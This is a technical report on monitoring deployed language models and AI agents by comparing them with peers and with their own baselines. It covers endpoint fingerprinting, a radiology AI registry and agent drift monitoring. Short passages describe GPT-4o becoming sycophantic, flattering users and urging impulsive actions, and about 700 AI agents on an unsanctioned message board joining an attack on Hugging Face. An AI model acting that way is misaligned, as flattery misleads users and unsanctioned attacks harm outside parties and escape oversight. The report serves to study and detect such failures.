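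*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that uses both kinds of baseline. It takes a "fingerprint" of an endpoint by sending it 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converting the answers into embeddings. Every few hours it takes a new fingerprint, measures the energy distance to the first one and runs a permutation test. It adds up the evidence from successive tests using a method that accounts for repeated checking. When the total passes a threshold, it records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

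To validate the system, Leshin and colleagues made five kinds of change to a model on their own server while the monitor took a fingerprint every hour.

| Change | Example | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Inference software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Quantization | 16 bits to 8 bits | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

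Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and a small reduction makes common answers only slightly more common. Detecting the reduction took 14,400 requests, which would have taken three days at one fingerprint every four hours. The monitor recorded exactly one change in each test, but the tests were too few and too short to establish how often it would raise false alarms over months.

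The peer comparison uses the same fingerprints. For each host, Leshin and colleagues measure the distance to the pooled answers of all the other hosts that serve the model over the same period, then divide it by the median of these distances:

divergence ratio = host's distance from the pool / median host's distance from the pool

If five hosts' distances are 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.09, the median is 0.03 and the last host has a ratio of 3. A given ratio doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in quality or a fixed false alarm rate. When all the hosts are nearly identical, random variation alone can give one of them a ratio of 2.

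Leshin and colleagues point out that the score, like other peer baselines, is sensitive to individual outliers but not to shifts that affect all hosts equally. An update that reaches the hosts at different times appears as a series of spikes. The first host to install a correct update would look anomalous, and later so would the last host still without it.

Leshin and colleagues' findings on real hosts come mostly from comparing each endpoint with its own past. In November 2025 they monitored several hosts of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The monitor detected no changes at Moonshot's own endpoint, but it detected a change with almost every new fingerprint of DeepInfra's. In December it detected a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. This supports a single alarm, but Leshin and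 colleagues report no test of the divergence ratio on hosts with known faults.

### The developer's own endpoint as the standard

Auditors cannot run their own reference copy of a closed model such as GPT-5, but they can query the developer's official endpoint. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* to check ten gateways, which are services that resell access to many companies' models. Their tool, VeriFlow, sends 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography, and records features of each answer, such as its correctness, length and number of reasoning steps. They trained a classifier for each of 24 models on answers from the official endpoints, then measured the share of each gateway's answers that the classifier attributed to the requested model.

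For GPT-5, the share was 97% on the official endpoint and ranged from 13% to 97% across the nine gateways that offered the model. Comparing the gateways only with each other would have worked fairly well, since their median was 89% and four of them were far below it. It would have worked less well for Claude Sonnet 4, where the official endpoint scored 97% but the median of six gateways was only 77%, so a gateway at 71% would have looked fairly normal.

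A low share could reflect substitution, but a gateway that adds its own instructions or shortens the conversation might also change the features. In the published version, which renames the tool GateScope, Lin and colleagues claim only to detect observable gaps, not to infer their internal causes.

Developers also run such checks. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the results with those from Moonshot's official endpoint. It focuses on tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to run a search or look up an order. One score measures whether the host's copy of the model calls a tool in the same cases as the official endpoint. Another, schema accuracy, is the share of the copy's tool calls that have a valid format.

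Moonshot set the pass mark for the first score by rerunning its own endpoint several times. For the version of Kimi K2 released in September 2025, the reruns averaged 84% agreement and the lowest was 82.7%, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. This is a sensible way to choose a threshold because the reruns show how much a working endpoint's output varies from run to run.

The two scores reveal different problems. In the results of 15 November 2025, every tool call from the host Groq was valid, but Groq's agreement score was only 69.5%. DeepInfra passed both checks, although Stability Monitor found it the least stable host the same month. An endpoint that keeps changing can still give acceptable answers, so an operator who needs reliable tool calls should test them directly.

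### When half the hosts have the same problem

Moonshot's results also include a case in which comparing hosts only with each other would miss the low scorers. Besides its own two endpoints, Moonshot tested 12 commercial hosts and two inference engines. Seven of these 14 had a schema accuracy of about 97% to 100%, and the other seven scored between 72% and 84%. The median was 90.6% and the scaled median absolute deviation was 14.0 points. The lowest score was therefore only 1.3 standard deviations below the median, and a three-sigma rule would not have flagged any of the 14. The lowest-scoring host was 28 points below the official endpoint, which scored 100%.

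vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains how such a problem can reach several hosts at once. An engineer ran the published Kimi K2 model on vLLM and got only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's endpoint. Because of a mismatch between vLLM and the model's prompt template, the software left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of replying. After Moonshot corrected the template, the engineer got 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325, or 76%.

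Some calls still failed because the model tried to use tools that weren't in the request. Moonshot's endpoint prevents this with a component that restricts the model to the tools in the request, but vLLM had no such component. The other engine and four commercial hosts scored between 72% and 73%, so they may have lacked it too. Hosts that build on the same few open-source engines will tend to inherit the same faults.

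A small calculation shows what happens to the divergence ratio as a fault spreads. Suppose that five hosts are identical except for a fault, that the affected hosts all have the same one, and that there is no sampling noise. The energy distance between a host and the pool then grows with the square of the difference between their answer distributions, which gives these ratios:

| Hosts with the fault | Ratio of a faulty host | Ratio of a healthy host |
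|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 16 | 1 |
| 2 of 5 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 16 |

The size of the fault cancels out, so a severe fault in two hosts gets the same ratio as a mild one. A second faulty host makes an obvious outlier doubtful, and a third makes the healthy hosts look faulty. SCOUT's test for identical results has the same weakness. Wang notes that a faulty value can't be distinguished from the expected one if a strict majority of processors hold it. When no value has a strict majority, SCOUT reports the comparison as inconclusive, which would also be the right verdict on Kimi's seven-against-seven split.

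### Choosing between peers and a reference copy

A reference copy avoids this problem, but it requires access to the weights, and running a large model locally takes expensive hardware. The later, broader set of checks described in Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Comparing ten hosts with one another by Stability Monitor's method takes 8,000 short requests and doesn't require a copy of the model.

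Testers who use a reference copy must also decide which differences to tolerate. Honest hosts choose different temperatures, penalties and system prompts (instructions added to every conversation), so a strict comparison with one copy will flag many of them. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that hosts' system prompts cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest hosts, and compares the model's tool choices instead.

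In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) allowed for such differences by raising the alarm threshold until a faithful copy would pass under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. With that threshold and 200 requests, an adapted version of Model Equality Testing never detected a host that answered 10% of requests with a different model. This task is harder than the one Gao and colleagues set, in which every answer came from the altered model.

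Their own method uses the fact that a setting such as temperature affects all the answers, while partial substitution affects only some. It has three steps:

1. Calculate how surprising each answer is according to the reference copy, compared with what that copy would typically write.
2. Find the single temperature at which the answers as a group are about as surprising as expected. This absorbs most of the effect of the host's settings.
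3. Count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and flag the host if there are too many, for example more than seven in 200.

The method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that the researchers classified as honest. In 13 of 16 test settings, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. An audit cost less than $0.16 in requests and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. The method did badly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model on the developer's platform, detecting at most 7% of cases when answers were long.

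The official endpoint can also differ from the published weights. One developer's endpoint applies a penalty by default, and Mei and colleagues' method flagged it in 27% of audits when they left penalties out of the legitimate configurations. Moonshot's endpoint has the extra component for tool calls, so a host that runs the published weights unchanged can still fail when compared with it. Moonshot also sells access to its endpoint, so it has a commercial interest in how the standard is set.

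Comparing hosts with one another is useful even when an auditor has a trusted reference copy, because that copy can be faulty. An auditor who had installed Kimi K2 on vLLM before the corrections would have judged every host against a copy that failed to make most of the expected tool calls. The working hosts would have looked faulty, but their results would also have closely matched one another, which is a good reason to check the reference.

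For routine monitoring, a reasonable compromise is to include the developer's endpoint in each round of requests but keep it out of the pool. With ten hosts, this raises the number of requests from 8,000 to 8,800. A host that starts to differ from both the pool and the developer's endpoint probably has a local problem. If the whole pool starts to differ from the developer's endpoint, either the hosts have changed together or the developer has changed its own service. Comparing each side with its earlier fingerprints will show which one changed.

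## Comparing clinical AI tools and AI agents across organisations

An auditor can send the same prompts to every host of a language model, but hospitals and companies use AI on their own patients and customers. Comparing their deployments therefore usually means comparing records of ordinary work, and differences in that work can look like differences in the AI. The most developed example of such a comparison is a registry of radiology tools.

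### How Assess-AI compares hospitals

The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body for US radiologists, launched the Assess-AI registry in November 2024 to monitor AI tools that analyse medical images. ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) lists twelve uses that the registry supports, such as detecting bleeding in the brain, blood clots in the lungs and neck fractures.

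Each site submits four kinds of data, according to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*: details of the scan, the AI tool's result, patient demographics and the text of the radiologist's report. Reports are free text and vary widely between hospitals, so a language model reads them. For brain bleeds, ACR's example prompt asks whether the radiologist reports a haemorrhage and tells the model to respond with positive or negative. ACR calls the answer "surrogate ground truth", because a model inferred it from the report and no radiologist labelled the case. The registry then compares the answer with the tool's result:

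concordance rate = scans on which the tool and the report agree / all scans compared

ACR's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) describes a monthly chart that shows a site's concordance rate beside the national rate for the same tool and use. Sites can also compare themselves with facilities that share their region, type, trauma level, or urban or rural setting, which are fixed categories like those discussed earlier.

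When disagreements increase, staff can open the individual cases and look for a cause. *ARCH-AI + Assess-AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) gives the example of a concordance rate that dips after a scanner's software upgrade. Filtering the results by scanner and software version would reveal the connection. Without a registry, hospitals that monitor their AI tend to do so by hand. In the interviews for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, manual comparison with radiology reports was a fairly common way to evaluate a tool. Ten participants weren't monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage.

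Little public data exists on participation. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported some time after the launch that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were negotiating contracts or connecting their systems. ARCH-AI, a related programme that recognises hospitals with good AI governance, had 22 health systems with 965 facilities. ACR requires ARCH-AI members to take part in Assess-AI, so the registry should grow, but its national figures may describe unusually well-run hospitals.

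ACR's announcements and guides include neither concordance rates from participating sites nor the number of faults the comparison has found. The registry is therefore good evidence that organisations can pool such data, but it is not yet good evidence that the comparison finds failing tools.

### What a concordance rate can miss

If a condition is rare, a broken tool can have a high concordance rate. Suppose radiologists report bleeding in 4% of a hospital's head scans. A tool that has stopped flagging anything will still agree with the other 96% of reports, which looks better than a national average of 94%. Calculating the rate separately for positive and negative reports reveals the fault, because the tool agrees with none of the positive ones.

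The 4% is realistic. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) studied 332,809 head scans from 37 US radiology practices. The AI tool, made by Aidoc, flagged 4.1% of them. Radiologists using the tool found 93.6% of the bleeds. If the tool and the radiologist both miss a bleed, a registry counts the scan as agreement. These shared misses may be more common when radiologists see the tool's result before they write their reports.

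The language model that reads the reports also makes mistakes. Rohren and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 Turbo had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.996. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. But *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) analysed reports on 29,766 head scans and found that the best models reached only 0.78. The studies used different reports and checks, so the gap doesn't show which figure is typical.

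Reading errors matter most when they vary between hospitals. Suppose a tool truly agrees with radiologists on 94% of scans everywhere, but the language model misreads 2% of reports at most hospitals and 6% at one where radiologists phrase their findings unusually. The measured concordance rate would be 92.2% at most hospitals and 88.7% at that one. It would look 3.5 points worse than its peers, although its tool works equally well. If the model misread 6% of reports everywhere, the measured rate would be equally low at every hospital, and none would stand out.

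### Different patients

Hospitals also differ in the patients they treat, which medical statisticians call case mix. Christoph Wald, chair of ACR's informatics commission, told Health Imaging (*ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms*) that a model is likely to work reasonably well at hospitals whose patients resemble those in its training data, but might not elsewhere.

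A lower rate can appear even if the tool performs identically on each type of patient. Suppose it agrees with radiologists on 97% of routine scans and 85% of scans of trauma patients, and that nationally a quarter of scans are of trauma patients. The national concordance rate is then

0.75 × 97% + 0.25 × 85% = 94%

At a trauma centre where 60% of scans are of trauma patients, the same tool would have a rate of 89.8%. If the centre's observed rate is 90%, its residual is −4 points against the national rate but +0.2 points against the rate expected for its patients. Using this expected rate in place of the national rate is called indirect standardisation.

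Comparing the trauma centre with other trauma centres is a cruder form of the same correction. It doesn't require classifying each scan, but it does require enough trauma centres. With only a few health systems in the registry, some groups could consist mostly of hospitals that share an owner, and perhaps radiologists and suppliers.

Case mix affects some measurements more than others. Coombs and colleagues note that a disease is often rarer among a hospital's patients than in the data behind a tool's regulatory approval, which lowers the tool's precision. A tool that correctly classifies 95% of scans with bleeding and 95% of scans without it has a precision of 68% at a hospital where 10% of patients have a bleed and 28% at one where 2% do. At both hospitals, it would agree with a perfect radiologist on 95% of scans.

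Adjusting for too much can hide a real fault. Rohren and colleagues found that the odds of a false positive were about seven times as high on Philips scanners, which would raise a probability of 5% to about 27%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the ground truth came from 200 reviewed cases, but *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* also reports large differences between machines in breast screening. If an operator compared Philips sites only with one another, they would all look normal, and their patients would still get the extra false positives. It's better to adjust for differences in patients, whom the hospital can't choose, but not for differences in equipment or settings, so that problems with them remain visible.

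### Small sites and the funnel plot

Even with identical patients, small sites vary more by chance. If the national concordance rate is p and a site submits n scans, the standard error of its rate (the typical size of a chance deviation) is

standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n]

A funnel plot applies this to every site at once. It shows each site as a point, with the number of scans on the horizontal axis and the concordance rate on the vertical axis. The limits around the national rate form curves that move closer together as the number of scans grows. The table gives the 95% limits for a national rate of 94%, and the disagreements at a site where the rate is 90%.

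| Scans | Standard error | 95% limits | Disagreements expected | Disagreements at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.4 points | 87.4% to 100% | 3 | 5 |
| 500 | 1.1 points | 91.9% to 96.1% | 30 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 0.3 points | 93.3% to 94.7% | 300 | 500 |

With 50 scans, the site is 1.2 standard errors below the national rate. About 18% of healthy sites that size would have five or more disagreements by chance, so there is no reason to investigate. With 5,000 scans, the same 90% is 11.9 standard errors below, which chance cannot plausibly explain. Reviewers can wait for more data from the small site. If it submits 50 scans a month and stays at 90%, it will be 4.1 standard errors below after a year, but a real fault would have affected patients throughout that year.

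ACR's chart marks a 95% confidence interval around the national rate. If ACR calculates it in the usual way, the interval measures uncertainty in the national rate and doesn't widen for small sites. With 100,000 scans nationally, it would run from 93.9% to 94.1%, so most healthy small sites would fall outside it. Hospital staff who read it as the range of normal performance would investigate many chance deviations. Even 95% limits that correctly accounted for each site's size would flag about 48 of 965 healthy facilities.

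For large sites, the funnel is usually too narrow, because its limits allow only for chance differences between healthy sites. Suppose healthy sites' true rates also vary with case mix, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Adding that variance to the chance variance puts the large site only 2.0 standard deviations below the national rate instead of 11.9. The small site's distance changes only from 1.2 to 1.0. More data can show whether a small site's deviation is due to chance, but interpreting a large site's deviation requires better adjustment for its patients.

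### What to compare between AI agents

Companies can compare AI agents on the same principle, using measurements that most agents already generate. Each of these measurements can also differ for harmless reasons.

| Measurement | Possible fault | Harmless difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per task | The agent repeats a call that keeps failing | Customer records are in two systems instead of one |
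| Escalation rate | The agent has lost access to the order database | Company policy sends large refunds to staff |
| Error rate | A tool now expects a different input format | The logging software counts retries as errors |
| Refusal rate | A new model version rejects ordinary requests | Customers often ask for legal advice |
| Cost per task | Accumulated instructions have made the prompt too long | Customers ask longer questions |

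Differences in logging make it harder to compare agents across companies. Some agent software exposes an agent's planning steps, memory reads and tool calls, while other software exposes mainly the agent's actions, according to *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring framework from the bank Barclays. Two companies therefore need to define a tool call or an error in the same way before they can compare how often each occurs.

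The tasks themselves are a bigger obstacle to comparing agents. Every hospital uses a brain-bleed tool to check whether a scan shows a bleed, and a radiologist checks too. Agents' tasks vary even within one company. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit agent that might check a simple bank reconciliation in one session and work through a complex set of documents in the next. Often nobody knows the correct answer for these tasks, human reviewers disagree, and language models used as judges give different scores on different runs.

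The correction for case mix also works for agents when companies can label tasks consistently. Suppose support agents typically escalate 24% of refund conversations and 8% of booking conversations, and the average company has equal numbers of each, so its rate is 16%. If 90% of one company's conversations are about bookings and the rest are about refunds, its expected rate is 9.6%. An observed rate of 16% would match the peer average but would be 6.4 percentage points higher than expected for that company's tasks.

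Labels can't capture every difference, though. A company that trusts a good agent may give it harder cases, which will raise its escalation rate. An auditor could avoid this problem by giving every agent the same test tasks, as with model hosts. But agents have different tools and follow different company policies, so the correct outcome may still differ. Test refunds also must not pay out real money.

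### The 45-agent scenario

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a March 2026 response to a NIST request for information, argues that separate monitoring hides fleet-wide patterns, and illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario involving 45 agents. The paper's wider list of threats began with prompts asking a generative AI model to reason about possible attacks. An expert then checked whether the results were plausible.

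A calculation with invented figures for the same number of agents shows why the argument is reasonable. Suppose an attack or a bad update raises the daily error rate of all 45 agents by one standard deviation of their usual variation, and each agent's monitor raises an alarm at two standard deviations above its usual rate. About one monitor raises an alarm on a normal day, compared with about seven on this day. If the alarms go to different teams, each team sees at most one small deviation, and most see nothing.

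Averaging the 45 readings makes the change obvious. If the agents' noise is independent, the average has a standard deviation 6.7 times smaller than one agent's rate, so the rise is 6.7 standard deviations of the average. If each pair of agents has a noise correlation of 0.1, the rise is still 2.9 standard deviations. This supports pooling records more than it supports peer baselines, which would cancel the change. The operator has to compare the fleet's average with the fleet's past averages.

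### MI9: the same agent and the same goal

MI9 deals with varied tasks in the opposite way, by comparing an agent only with itself when it had the same goal. For each goal, such as handling a refund, it records how often the agent uses each tool and performs each kind of step. It then measures how far recent behaviour is from that baseline, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

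Here p is the share of a given step in the baseline, q is its share now, and m is the average of p and q. The result is 0 for identical behaviour and 1 for behaviour with no steps in common.

Suppose an agent handling refunds normally spends 60% of its tool calls on looking up orders, 30% on issuing refunds and 10% on escalating to staff. This week the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%, a divergence of 0.05. If the calls are independent, chance alone would produce a divergence of only about 0.004 on average with 100 calls, so 0.05 would suggest a real change. With 10 calls, chance would produce about 0.04, so 0.05 would be weak evidence of a change.

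For measurements such as response time, MI9 uses a rank test instead. MI9 treats drift as a risk factor that may lead to closer monitoring or human review. It adopts a new baseline only when an agent's declared change of goal fits its behaviour. Otherwise, an agent could explain away a fault by declaring a new goal.

Comparing by goal removes much of the variation between tasks but not the effect of shared shocks, so combining it with peer comparison could help. An operator could calculate the same divergence between an agent's refund work and that of its peers, provided the companies define goals and steps in the same way. Wang and colleagues propose a similar method for new agents, whose first baseline can come from agents with similar objectives.

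In an evaluation on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing tools. Language models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and judged the results. The 99.81% figure covers all of MI9's components, including its permission checks and rules about the order of actions, so it doesn't measure how well the drift detection works on its own.

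### Measured tests on agents

Nobody appears to have published a test that compares agents across organisations where the researchers know which agents are faulty. The closest quantitative test is by Boston and colleagues, who compared 220 runs of a single early-stage audit system on synthetic documents. They inserted five types of error into some of the documents, then calculated z-scores to compare the documents within each run and to compare each run with all the others.

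Runs with inserted errors looked the same as clean runs, because more basic defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the errors' effect. A separate check of the system's structure found one such defect that comparing runs could not have found, because it was present in every run. Comparing runs did produce more serious findings than comparing documents within a run. About 24% of the findings from comparing runs were in the second-highest severity class, which requires human review, while all the findings from within runs were in a lower class.

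The test provides little evidence about mature agents, and it compared repeated runs of one system rather than separate deployments. It does suggest that an operator should fix an agent's constant defects before relying on comparisons to find occasional ones. Thresholds also need to suit the size of the group. Boston and colleagues used a threshold of 3 for time measurements, but runs typically had about ten documents. In a group that small, a score can't reach 3 if the document being tested is included in the calculation, so that threshold would never flag anything within such a run.

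### Who holds the records

Assess-AI shows how much work it takes to compare institutions. Each site signs a participation agreement and a contract covering patient data, then installs ACR's software on its own system. The software removes patients' identities before sending anything, and the only protected health information it must include is the date of the scan. No organisation can see another's results. If a site wants to investigate a disagreement, it links the case back to the patient behind its own firewall.

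The service also has to be worth paying for. ACR charges between $1,500 and $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations, plus $500 for organisations new to its registries. ACR's *Interest Form* offers the first year free to organisations that enrol in ARCH-AI. Hospitals want ARCH-AI recognition, so the offer gives them a reason to share data.

Vendors have customers at many sites, so they may be well placed to run such comparisons. In August 2026, twelve US health systems that together care for nearly 20 million patients a year formed a consortium with the vendor Aidoc (Imaging Technology News, *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium*, 2026). But a vendor that evaluates its own product has an interest in the result, so hospitals should be able to check the calculations.

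For AI agents, the records are more scattered. The company that deploys an agent has the agent's logs and knows what happened afterwards, such as whether a customer complained again. The model's vendor may handle requests from thousands of agents but usually doesn't see those outcomes. A business that sells ready-made support agents may see both logs and outcomes for all its customers, which puts it in the best position to compare their deployments. An outside auditor sees only the records that the contracts allow it to see.

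Those contracts can rule out even simple comparisons. Conversations contain personal data, and a customer may forbid the vendor to use them for anything except providing the service, or require the vendor to delete them immediately. Escalation rates and costs per task are also commercially sensitive, and exchanging them directly with competitors could raise questions under competition law.

However, much of the comparison needs only counts. Each company could report how many refund and booking conversations its agent handled last week and how many it escalated. A neutral body could calculate the expected rates and give each company only its own residual and the peer average. In a small group, companies could still infer each other's rates. If two companies of equal size have an average escalation rate of 20%, the one with a rate of 16% can work out that the other's is 24%. The body would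 therefore need a minimum group size, and agents with unusual tasks might have too few peers to meet it.

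## Shared shocks and shared faults

A peer comparison cancels whatever all the deployments have in common, whether or not it is harmful. In the opening example, either a postal strike or a bad model update could have raised all forty-one support agents' escalation rates by 16 points. The comparison should cancel the effect of the strike, which is a harmless shared shock, but not the effect of the update, which is a shared fault.

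Both events belong to f(t), the movement common to all deployments, so a better peer baseline can't separate them. The divergence ratio that Leshin and colleagues use for model hosts can't separate them either. The operator needs other evidence, such as the group's past behavior, the vendor's release dates or a copy of the agent that didn't receive the update.

### When part of the group has the fault

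Many shared faults reach only some of the deployments. Let p be the share of the peers that have the same fault, and d the amount by which it raises a reading. The peer mean then rises by pd, which gives these residuals:

faulty deployment = d − pd = d(1 − p)

healthy deployment = −pd

With the median, by contrast, a faulty deployment's residual stays near d while fewer than half of the peers have the fault, because the middle reading comes from a healthy deployment. Once more than half have it, the middle reading comes from a faulty deployment, so the faulty deployments look nearly normal and the healthy ones look too low by almost d.

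The table shows the average residuals for a fault of 16 points, with a large peer group and private noise that has a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Share of peers with the fault | Faulty, against mean | Healthy, against mean | Faulty, against median | Healthy, against median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +14.4 | −1.6 | +15.7 | −0.3 |
| 0.4 | +9.6 | −6.4 | +14.1 | −1.9 |
| 0.6 | +6.4 | −9.6 | +1.9 | −14.1 |

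The median is clearly the better baseline at 0.4, but at 0.6 it is more misleading than the mean because it produces large residuals only for the healthy agents. The mean produces large residuals for both groups, which at least suggests that the agents have split. A histogram of the raw rates would show the split directly, with one clump near 16% and another near 32%. It wouldn't show which clump is healthy, but each agent's own history would show whether it had changed.

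Alarms can fail long before half the group is faulty if the operator estimates normal variation from the same day's readings. Two clumps have a large standard deviation, and however big the fault is, a faulty deployment's average z-score can't exceed

√((1 − p)/p)

This limit is 3 when a tenth of the peers share the fault and 1.2 when 40% do, so a three-sigma rule would miss most of the faulty agents in both cases. The median and the MAD work well when a tenth of the peers are faulty, but at 40% the scaled MAD grows from 2 points to 5.8, and a faulty agent scores only 2.4. Estimating the normal spread from earlier days is safer, because even the residual of 9.6 is 4.8 standard deviations when measured against the usual 2 points.

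Sometimes most of the deployments being compared are faulty. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Comparing these agents with one another would have flagged the ones that stayed out.

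### Two incidents: GPT-4o and Claude

In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

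OpenAI doesn't discuss peer comparison, so what such a comparison could have detected has to be inferred. After Friday, comparing users or companies that relied on the updated model would have revealed little, because they all had the same version. Before the release, OpenAI had a suitable comparison group, because it had given the new version to a small number of users while the rest kept the old one. It had compared the two groups' ratings, preferences and usage.

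That comparison favoured the update because the people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The comparison group was adequate, but none of the checks before release measured sycophancy. A test of how often each version endorsed a user's false statement might have revealed the difference.

The Claude incident of August and September 2025 was almost the opposite. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of hardware and offers them through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs, each affecting only some requests.

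| Bug | Began | Where it occurred | Possible comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers meant for very long ones | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour | Google's platform, with under 0.0004% |
| Wrong characters appeared in answers | 25 August | Three models on Anthropic's own service, on Google-designed chips (TPUs) | Amazon's and Google's platforms |
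| A compiler bug sometimes excluded the likeliest next word | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly two other models, on Anthropic's own service | Amazon's and Google's platforms |

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another.

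A peer comparison uses differences between platforms, but the groups compared would have had to match the fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that users complain about 2% of normal answers and 10% of answers from the wrong servers. On 5 August the overall complaint rate would have risen to 2.06%. Detecting that rise at three standard errors would have taken about 870,000 answers from Anthropic's service and as many from an unaffected platform. In the worst hour the rate would have been 3.3%, and about 2,800 answers from each would have been enough. From the first day, comparing short requests on the long-request servers with short requests on ordinary servers would have needed only about 150 answers from each.

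Comparing customers might also have helped, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, which concentrated the bad answers among certain users.

A similar problem arose in March and April 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three changes that reached different users at different times and together looked like a broad decline in quality. One change had a bug that made the agent repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Comparing those sessions with uninterrupted ones might have isolated the bug. Another change lowered the default amount of reasoning, and most users kept the new default. The few who chose a higher setting could have been a comparison group, though their tasks were probably harder than average.

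### Why AI deployments share faults

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they tend to have the same weaknesses. Companies that choose different models may still depend on the same host or inference engine, as the hosts of Kimi K2 did. Updates can also cause shared faults, because one release can change thousands of deployments within hours. Google's *Canarying Releases* reports that releases of software or settings trigger most of Google's incidents.

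Choosing peers that run different models helps, but less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the mistakes of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

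Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging shared mistakes, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and scored each pair's shared mistakes on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how similarly the models wrote by compressing their answers together, since compression saves more space when two texts share patterns. The pairs that wrote most similarly averaged 0.167 for shared mistakes, and the least similar averaged 0.086. Choosing models that write differently might therefore halve the shared mistakes beyond chance, but wouldn't eliminate them. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost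 no difference.

Forecasting errors are more strongly correlated across models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. If three equally accurate models have an error correlation of 0.78, averaging their forecasts removes only 15% of the error variance, compared with 67% if their errors were independent.

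Programs written by AI also fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models attempt 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

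*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 programs written to the same specification on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many made the same geometric mistake, although different vendors' agents had written them in different programming languages. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of all the individual failures came from one very bad program, which voting easily outweighs. Voting couldn't remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

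Researchers disagree about how much of this agreement reflects a shared weakness in the models. Two unrelated models will both fail on a hard question, so they agree more often than their accuracies alone predict. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the questions that Kim and colleagues had used. After adjusting for each question's difficulty, it found that much of the correlation disappeared and some of it became slightly negative.

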